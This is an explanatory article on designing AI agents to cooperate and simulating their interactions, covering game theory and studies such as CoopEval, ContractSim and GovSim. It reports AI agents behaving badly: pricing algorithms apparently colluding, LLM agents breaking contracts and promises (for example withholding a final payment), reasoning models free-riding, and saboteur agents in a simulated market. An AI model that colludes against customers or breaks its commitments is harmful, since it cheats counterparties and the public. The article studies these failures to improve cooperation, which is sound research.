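# Designing AI systems for cooperation and simulating their interactions before deployment

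## Why AI agents are designed and tested as groups

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. Many recent ones are LLM agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) chooses the actions. These agents increasingly work among others that have different owners and goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports that groups of them already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. In response, researchers design agents, and the rules around them, so that the agents cooperate. They also run many agents together in a multi-agent simulation to see how the whole system behaves before it is released. The simulation is a computed environment in which the agents respond to one another and change their shared situation.

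### The prisoner's dilemma

A group can do badly even when each member does its own job well. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the story about two prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues used in *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. There are four possible results, with the row player's points first:

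| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one more point in both cases, so a row player who wants points should defect whatever the column player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

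The result (1, 1) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. The result (2, 2) is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff to 3 by defecting. More information about the other player wouldn't help, because the argument only requires each player to know its own payoffs.

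Any situation like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Here both players prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1), but each would most like to be the only defector. Mixed motives seem to be the norm. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of two-player games with two choices each. The catalogue contains 144 games, distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest.

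A tester who watched either player alone would judge it competent, because it picked the action that best served its goal. The loss shows up in the players' total, which falls from 4 points to 2. That total is a system-level outcome, a property of the whole group that no single agent has, such as total welfare, price level or collapse. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon be interacting.

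### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate, meaning that their actions don't fit together. To show this, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the driving habits of different countries. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately created the conflict, the failure rate doesn't predict how often this would happen on real roads. But either habit works if every driver shares it, so both copies would have passed if tested one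 at a time.

In the report's broad sense, conflict is any result in a mixed-motive setting where some other result would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It doesn't require hostility. The (1, 1) result in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Another would be an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but once everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody means to keep. Aligning each agent with its own user, or making it pursue what the user wants, doesn't solve this problem. If anything, it reproduces the users' own conflicts of interest more quickly.

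Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms others. Suppose the two players in the table are shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The result (2, 2) is now the bad one, because the table leaves out the customers who pay those prices. Competition is supposed to push the shops to (1, 1). Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A 2020 working paper they cite found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude, though the collusion is inferred from prices.

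More cooperation is not always better, so a designer has to consider who is outside the agreement. Making agents more capable won't solve every problem either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what everyone else wants, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

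### Changing the agent or changing the rules

A designer who dislikes (1, 1) can work on the players or on the game.

Changing the player means, for example, telling a language model to adopt a considerate persona or training it further on examples of moral choices. If this succeeds completely, the agent counts the other player's points as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent counts a total of 4 for cooperating with a cooperator and 3 for defecting. Against a defector, it counts 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. It therefore always cooperates, and two such agents reach (2, 2). But when one of them plays a selfish agent, it scores 0 and the selfish agent scores 3. Tewolde and colleagues raise the related worry that this approach depends on every user or model provider choosing to deploy considerate agents, when they have an incentive not to.

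The alternative is a cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules of an interaction that makes cooperation worthwhile even for selfish parties. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, one player binds itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The second player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it is better off cooperating. Repeated play and enforceable contracts are other mechanisms, and shared infrastructure can have a similar effect, as with a navigation app that routes many cars at once or a charge for driving at busy hours. This approach has a different weakness. It requires someone with the authority to set the rules, and promises that players can't quietly drop.

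Dafoe and colleagues make a similar distinction between the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, and that of a planner, who wants the whole population to do well. The same person may need both perspectives, since a planner who misunderstands what the individuals want will write rules that they evade or ignore.

### What stands in for the agent in a simulation

After a design change, someone has to find out how the group behaves. In simulations, researchers represent the agents with hand-written rules, programs that learn by trial and error, or language models.

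The earliest simulated agents followed hand-written rules. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of neighbourhoods, members of two groups occupy the cells of a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours of the same group moves to an empty cell. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours can split the whole grid into separate blocks, as Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues recount in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026). In one run in *Eco3S* (2026), a framework for simulating economies and societies, an index of segregation rose from 0.29 to 0.74. Average satisfaction also rose, from about 60 to 67, so a survey of the individuals would have shown an improvement. Anyone can read and rerun such rules and see which rule produced which pattern, but the agents do only what the researcher thought of. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), this limitation makes simulated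 people too simple to reproduce the dynamics of real ones.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its behaviour instead of following rules written by the researcher. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Over many rounds it can develop a strategy that nobody specified. Two agents that learn independently in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each rewarded with its own points, tend to learn to defect. The researcher still has to choose the reward. For simulated societies, *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) identifies the difficulty of writing a reward that reflects complex human motives as the main obstacle. It is also hard to compare agents across different sets of rules. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers must build rule-based and reinforcement-learning agents for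 one particular set of rules, so it is unclear what "the same agent" would be under another.

A language model largely avoids that problem, because it can read a description of almost any situation and act in it. It may also be the model that a company intends to deploy, so that the simulation contains the product itself. Whether the product behaves the same way outside the simulation is a separate question, known as external validity. Unlike a fixed rule, however, a language model can misread a description, give different answers to the same question, or react to a change of wording that ought not to matter.

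Blando and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by adding a language model to Schelling's grid. The model judged which neighbours were similar to one agent, and everything else stayed the same. Some of the smaller models failed even at this simple task, or became unusable when they had to handle several neighbours in a row. Larger models succeeded, and the simulation then evolved as it had with the ordinary rule, but far more slowly. This is reassuring about the method, but it is a weak test, because only one of roughly 320 agents used a language model, and the model did not decide whether that agent moved.

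### From Axelrod's tournaments to cooperative AI

The best-known early simulations of cooperation used hand-written rules. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980) reported a tournament for computer programs, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in the second tournament, described in Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), although the 62 entrants had been able to study the first. Axelrod concluded that a player should not defect first, should answer a defection, and should then forgive. Later work suggests that this lesson applies less generally. Tit for tat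 can never outscore the partner it is playing, as Rapoport, Seale and Colman observed in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015); it wins on its total score across many partners. When they regrouped the first tournament's scores into heats and a final, it won only 11% of the time. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, but it lost its lead when 1% of moves were accidental errors. In a field of 272 programs, strategies that researchers had trained by machine took most of the top places, and the best of the 1980 entries came sixteenth. How well an agent does depends heavily on its population, the set of agents it shares the system with.

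Forty years after Axelrod, Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperation as a research programme for AI in its own right. They argued that the field had concentrated on contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can benefit from cooperating. Around 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on such contests, compared with 2% for economics papers. The programme has four parts, which they illustrate with traffic. Understanding means working out what others know and want, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes warning the vehicles behind about debris on the road. Commitment matters when one driver would make room for another, but only if the other will actually change lanes. Institutions are the rules and norms that apply to everybody, from which side of the road to drive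 on to the price of using it at rush hour. Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' goals as given and leave others to work out how to align an agent's goals with its owner's. They also warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders. Testing has been slow to follow. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues went through the hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on three public leaderboards and could identify only two that dealt with multi-agent systems.

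## Four changes to the rules, compared across six models

Game theorists have long known of rule changes that give players an incentive to cooperate, but experimenters had mostly tried them one at a time, in one or two games. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same six language models on the same games under four cooperation mechanisms. The mechanisms let players meet repeatedly, see each other's records, hand their move to a mediator, or sign a contract about payments. Players can still make every original move, including defecting, and no mechanism adds points from outside the game.

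Talk alone doesn't count as a mechanism. A player who has promised to cooperate still earns one point more by defecting, so a selfish player will make the promise and break it.

### The four games

One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. The other three add more choices, more players or unequal roles.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller who undercuts to 4 earns 6. Undercutting is also profitable from 4 and from 3, so two selfish sellers end up at 2.

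In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, so keeping the point is always better for the individual. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5 points, and if nobody does, each ends with 1.

In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while the owner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests more and the owner shares, each gets 10 points. If the owner keeps the returns instead, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. A selfish owner therefore never shares, so an investor who foresees this doesn't invest more, and each gets 4.

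### Repetition

When the same players meet again and again, a defection today can cost them cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect in every round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. A player who keeps cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) points.

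A player who defects now gets 3 points in this round and 1 in every later round, because both players then defect forever:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ) points.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. CoopEval sets δ at 0.8, so cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7.

The players must not know which round is the last. If both knew that the game would end after round ten, they would defect in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Expecting this, they would also defect in round nine, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

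The models in CoopEval saw only the last three rounds, but that should be enough to make defection unprofitable. A defector gains 1 point by defecting, then loses 1 point in each round of retaliation. Over three rounds, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points.

### Reputation

Under reputation, players get a new random partner every round. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so retaliation has to come from other players who have seen the defector's record. If they all retaliate, the scores are the same as under repetition, 10 points against 7.

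Tewolde and colleagues tried two kinds of record. The basic record shows what the partner did in its last three rounds and what its opponents did in those rounds. The extended record also shows what those opponents and their own opponents did in earlier rounds.

The extra history matters because a defection can be a punishment. If Agent 7 defected in the last round, it may have cheated a cooperative partner or punished a known cheat. A group that can't tell the difference will punish members who punish cheats. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among LLM agents, describes two classic ways to assign reputations. Under image scoring, a player's reputation depends only on its own moves, while under second-order norms it also depends on whom the player was playing. CoopEval's proof for the extended record relies on a second-order norm called standing. Everyone starts in good standing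 and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. Agent 7 therefore keeps its good standing if it defected against a cheat.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It announces its whole plan in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's points are then:

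| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would. If both players delegate, each gets 2, but a player who defected instead would get 1.

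The plan for a lone delegator makes this safe. A mediator that cooperated for everyone who delegated would leave a lone delegator with 0 points against a defector. It would also give each player an incentive to let the other delegate, then defect and earn 3 points.

### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose that whenever one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector must give the cooperator p points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − p and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns p and defecting earns 1. If p is above 1, cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. With p = 2, for example, a cooperator always gets 2 and a defector always gets 1, so both players cooperate and the transfer is never made.

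CoopEval's contracts attach a bonus or a fine to each move. The other players fund the bonuses and receive the fines. A bonus of 1 for cooperating plus a fine of 1 for defecting has the same effect as p = 2, because the payments cancel out when both players make the same move. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

The models also had to write the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of. The software then picked the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

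### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues combine these arguments in their Theorem 1. It applies to any game in which the players each move once, at the same time, and some outcome is strictly better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. With mediation or contracts, the players can get the payoffs of that better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition, or with reputation and the extended record, if the chance of another round is high enough.

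A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that holds from every point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach. This rules out empty threats. Under grim trigger, for example, a player facing permanent defection does best by defecting, so the threat is believable. For the basic reputation record, and for records limited to a few rounds like those in the experiments, the proof guarantees only an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

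The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. A player who expects everyone else to always defect gains nothing by cooperating. A contract needs every player's signature, so signing achieves nothing if the other player refuses. If the other player defects without using the mediator, a player gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects.

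Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, studied reinforcement-learning agents that can agree to contracts that transfer rewards depending on what each agent does. Some of these contracts eliminate all wasteful equilibria, though Tewolde and colleagues note that they can divide the gains very unequally. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that the prisoner's dilemma stays unsolved, even in theory, if each player can commit to payments without the other's consent.

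### How the six models did

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points. In the fixed match-ups, every possible combination of models, including copies of the same one, played each game under each mechanism three times. Under the reputation mechanism, partners changed each round. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

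The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, calculated from the paper's average payoffs. A score of 0% means they did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
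| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, basic record** | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, extended record** | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

All the mechanisms improved the average, but by very different amounts, even though each can in theory support full cooperation. The order at the top is less certain. Contracts lead mainly because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they are level with mediation, and in the trust game repetition comes first. The paper's margins of error on the overall averages are ±4 percentage points for contracts, ±8 for mediation and ±14 for repetition. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later post about the project, Tewolde also warns that the ranking compares particular implementations. A better-designed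 reputation system might do much better.

Models can also earn very different shares when the average is high. Contract payments only move points between players, so a model can earn more than it would under full cooperation. Gemini without reasoning scored 114% under contracts, while Claude scored 56%. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, though its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

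### How good the proposed contracts were

Most of the models could design workable contracts for the simpler games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the public goods game 94% did. The trust game was harder. Claude succeeded 83% of the time, and the other models 50–67%. A proposed mediator passed if delegating to it would be a Nash equilibrium. The proposals passed 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and noticeably less often in the other two games.

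The vote then filtered out many of the bad proposals. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often. The group therefore needed only one competent drafter. Mediation was weak at the last step because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't reliably delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best and then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better than mediation.

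But these contracts were very simple, with one number for each move. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had newer models negotiate something closer to a business deal. In their ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer agree in ordinary English on prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. Ingredient prices can rise, food can spoil and deliveries can fall short. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the deals left a party worse off than no deal at all. In one of the most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models included no terms for supply shortages unless the prompt suggested such clauses. Contracts may therefore have succeeded in CoopEval partly because they had so little to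 cover.

### What happens when successful models spread

The averages above give each model an equal place in the population. In practice, people may switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues approximate this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types with higher payoffs become more common. If x_i is model i's share of the population and f_i is its average payoff against the current mix, its share at the next step is

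x_i × e^(0.1 f_i) ÷ Σ_j [x_j × e^(0.1 f_j)].

The denominator sums over all the models so that their shares add up to 1. A model that earns one point more than another grows by about 10.5% relative to it at each step, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. If that gap stayed the same, two models that started with equal shares would have shares in a ratio of roughly 150 to 1 after 50 steps. The researchers gave the six models equal starting shares and ran 1,000 steps.

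With no mechanism, this lowered the average from 7% of the possible gain to 2%. GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and it disappeared because the others took advantage of it. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the average rose to between 99% and 100%. Models that fail to cooperate score lower under these mechanisms and become rarer. Under mediation, for instance, a model that refuses to delegate gets at most 1 point against a partner that delegates to a well-designed mediator, when it could have had 2. The reliable models then meet one another more often and score even higher.

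The models don't change during this process. The final figures describe a population without the weaker models, so they don't forecast a market in which all six remain in use. The process also selects only among the original six models, none of which had been built to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde lists tests against stronger and more strategic agents as ongoing work. There are no figures for reputation, because partners change every round and the researchers couldn't build the table of match-up results that the method needs.

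### Whether the model or the instruction caused the defection

Defecting is the right move for an agent told to maximise its own points, so the 7% baseline shows that the models understood the task and followed the instruction. It provides little evidence of how they would treat a partner if a user hadn't told them to be selfish. Tewolde and colleagues gave this instruction because a game is only a dilemma if the points capture everything the players care about.

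Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models may have done best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it appears so often in their training data. The prompts left out the games' names and labelled the moves A0 and A1, but in a sample transcript Gemini 3 Flash still recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and worked out that A1 was the dominant move.

Earlier studies had attributed lower cooperation to reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in repeated public goods games where players could pay to punish one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) gives the contribution rates as 69–94%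 for traditional models and 27–63% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, which reasoned explicitly towards free-riding.

More recent results fit this pattern less well. In CoopEval, Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Gemini defected as consistently as the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would blur the distinction. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in LLM agents, found the opposite pattern. Without information about a partner's reputation, its reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and its instruction-tuned models 20%. The studies used different games, prompts and models, so whether a model reasons is probably a poor guide to whether it will cooperate.

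A more direct test is to keep the model fixed and change the instruction, as Sajja and Zimmermann did in ContractSim. They gave the three newer models ready-made catering contracts and paired them with a program that honoured its side until the model broke the contract, then stopped dealing. There was no other penalty. When the prompt simply told the models to maximise their earnings, they broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Among the customers, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract most often. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, which is the last-round problem described above.

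Breach rates fell to 2.8–13.1% after the researchers added either a direct instruction not to break the contract first or the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. The instruction evidently accounts for much of the behaviour. But with both additions in the prompt, customers' earnings fell towards those of a program that always honours its contracts unless cheated, and suppliers' earnings fell well below that level. A company that cares only about profit would therefore have a reason to leave such guidance out.

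### Who enforces a contract outside a game

In CoopEval, the software transfers the points as soon as the players have made their moves, so nobody can sign a contract and then refuse to hand over the points. The software also carries out the mediator's plan exactly. ContractSim removes this enforcement, which leads to the 16–90% breach rate. The models broke contracts about as often when compliance was 95% likely to succeed as when it was 55% likely, so bad luck with supplies wasn't the main cause.

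*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of enforcing an agreement. In its game, two players cross a board of coloured tiles, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player holds mostly one colour, so on many boards they need each other's chips. They can promise to cover a partner's later steps, but on average the models broke 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

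Some pairs could also negotiate a contract that a separate language model turned into code. The code transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of the promised chips scored zero. With these contracts, the pairs' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model read the negotiation at each turn to decide whether a move was covered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language.

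The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the coded ones, but players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades, apparently because they believed the contract already gave them enough. A contract can therefore do harm even when someone enforces it, if the parties overestimate what it covers. Most of the models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves, so these figures provide little evidence about contracts between different models.

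Ng and Shen found a different cost in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. A trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Over 200 rounds, the researchers also added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. They compared eight sets of rules by the total points that an average honest trader earned:

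| Rules | Points per honest trader |
|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 1,556 |
| **Messages only** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 1,130 |
| **Reputation** | 1,105 |

Of the other four sets of rules, which included fines from a regulator and the freedom to drop a trading partner, some did better than messages alone and some did worse. Mediation did best, as it nearly had in CoopEval, but contracts did worse than no mechanism. Traders had to propose, review and sign each contract, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Traders breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice as much as one unit of goods.

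Ng and Shen's results aren't fully comparable with CoopEval's. Their traders dealt with the same seven to nine neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered how each had behaved, so even the "messages only" market included repetition, which left less for a contract to add. Each figure also comes from a single run with a single model. When the researchers later added hostile agents to sabotage the mediated market, the most damaging prompt cut honest traders' earnings by 13%, but the first one they tried raised them by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those clumsy saboteurs gave honest traders more people to trade with. Random variation could also be part of the reason. If so, it could also explain the 7–9% gap between the messages-only market and the contract and reputation markets, though mediation's 29% lead is harder to explain that way.

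Outside a game, the operator of a trading platform could do the software's job by holding both parties' money and releasing it when they meet the terms. That works for terms the operator can check, such as whether a payment arrived on time, but less well for the quality of advice or for events nobody foresaw. A mediator needs a trustworthy operator too, since delegating to it is safe only if it follows the plan it announced.

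### Why reputation did so poorly

In CoopEval, the extended record reduced the share of the gain from 32% to 23%, although in theory it should help because it distinguishes cheats from those who punish them. Models also generally did better with shorter histories. In the prisoner's dilemma, they achieved 54% of the gain when the extended record covered two rounds and 36% when it covered three. The prompt presents this history as a branching list of who played whom and what each had done before, and the models may have struggled to use it. In their reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more than under any other mechanism.

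Too much text can't be the whole explanation, though. With the basic record, the models achieved 54% of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 0.7, but only 32% when it was 0.9. A higher chance of another round should give a selfish player more reason to protect its reputation, so the models don't seem to have made the calculation the theory assumes.

The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, as the theory recommends, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A selfish agent has no reason to build a good record if its partners don't reward it. Some of this difference may come from timing, since partners without a record appear only in the first round, before anyone has been cheated. Even in that round, all the models except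 the two Geminis defected or undercut at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so much of the population had a poor record from the beginning.

Tewolde suggests that the agents lacked an agreed way to read the records. The standing norm works only if everybody applies it, and the models in CoopEval had no chance to agree on one. Contracts and mediators were proposed and put to a vote, after which everyone faced the same terms. A fairer comparison would let the players vote on a norm as well, or build one into the record by labelling each player as good or bad.

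Some evidence suggests that a simpler signal would help. In *SODE*, which showed each agent a public score for its partner, cooperation generally rose with the score. But Ng and Shen's market also used a score, and reputation still came slightly below messages alone. Their score may have reacted too slowly. It kept 90% of its old value after each trade, so a trader with a perfect score of 1.0 could cheat five times in a row and still have 0.59.

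A simple score can also mislead. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a follow-up to CoopEval, gave agents a single number for how similar their partner was to them. An agent might cooperate with a similar partner because a partner that tends to make the same decisions will probably cooperate if the agent does. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but according to Tewolde, it made little difference whether the number came from a meaningful comparison of the two models' behaviour or was arbitrary.

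## Changing the agents: a shared fishery and groups seeded with cooperators

A company that sends its agent into a shared environment often can't set the rules there, but it can change the agent's instructions (prompting) or train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). Researchers have tried both, and some have asked whether a few cooperative agents can lead the agents around them to cooperate.

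### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model live off a shared resource. In one version, they are fishermen on a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. The simulation then publishes the catches, and the agents discuss them in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently and the run ends. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 months.

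If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100. The group can do this for ever, and each agent gets 120 tons a year. If each agent tries to catch 12 tons, the lake is empty in month three:

| Month | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| **2** | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| **3** | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, so the extra 2 tons a month cost it almost three quarters of its yearly catch.

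A single agent still has an incentive to take more. If one agent takes 11 tons while the others keep to 10, the lake starts the next month 2 tons short, and the group has to catch 2 tons less to let it recover. If all five share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons, so the agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead.

CoopEval prompted the models to maximise their own points in games where that means defecting. GovSim's prompt gives each fisherman the goal of maximising his income "in the long run over many months". Five agents that empty the lake in the first month get only 20 tons each, a very poor result by that standard. GovSim therefore tests foresight and arithmetic at least as much as willingness to cooperate.

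### How many groups survived

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three stories. Besides the fishery, they used a pasture where shepherds graze their sheep and a river that factories pollute. The arithmetic is the same in all three. Only five models ever lasted 12 months, and the table shows in how many of the five runs they did so:

| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
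| **GPT-4o** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **GPT-4-turbo** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Qwen-110B** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **GPT-4** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. Even the groups that survived didn't always manage the lake well. GPT-4o's fishermen averaged only 71 of the 120 tons they could each have caught.

GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake in every run but never the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because the agents track only one quantity, whereas shepherds must consider both sheep and grass. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that changing the story had an even larger effect. They replaced the fish with rubbish that builds up in a shared house, and each housemate decided how much to clear away. Eight of eleven models lasted 12 months in every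 run, compared with three of the eleven when fishing. The housemates sometimes discussed a rota, which the fishermen never did. The models may have been drawing on what people usually write about chores. If so, success in one story is weak evidence that a model will succeed in another with the same payoffs.

To test the skills behind survival, Piatti and colleagues also asked each model, on its own, how much it would catch in various situations. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, but the models that did so more often also kept the resource alive for longer. Differences in this rate accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time.

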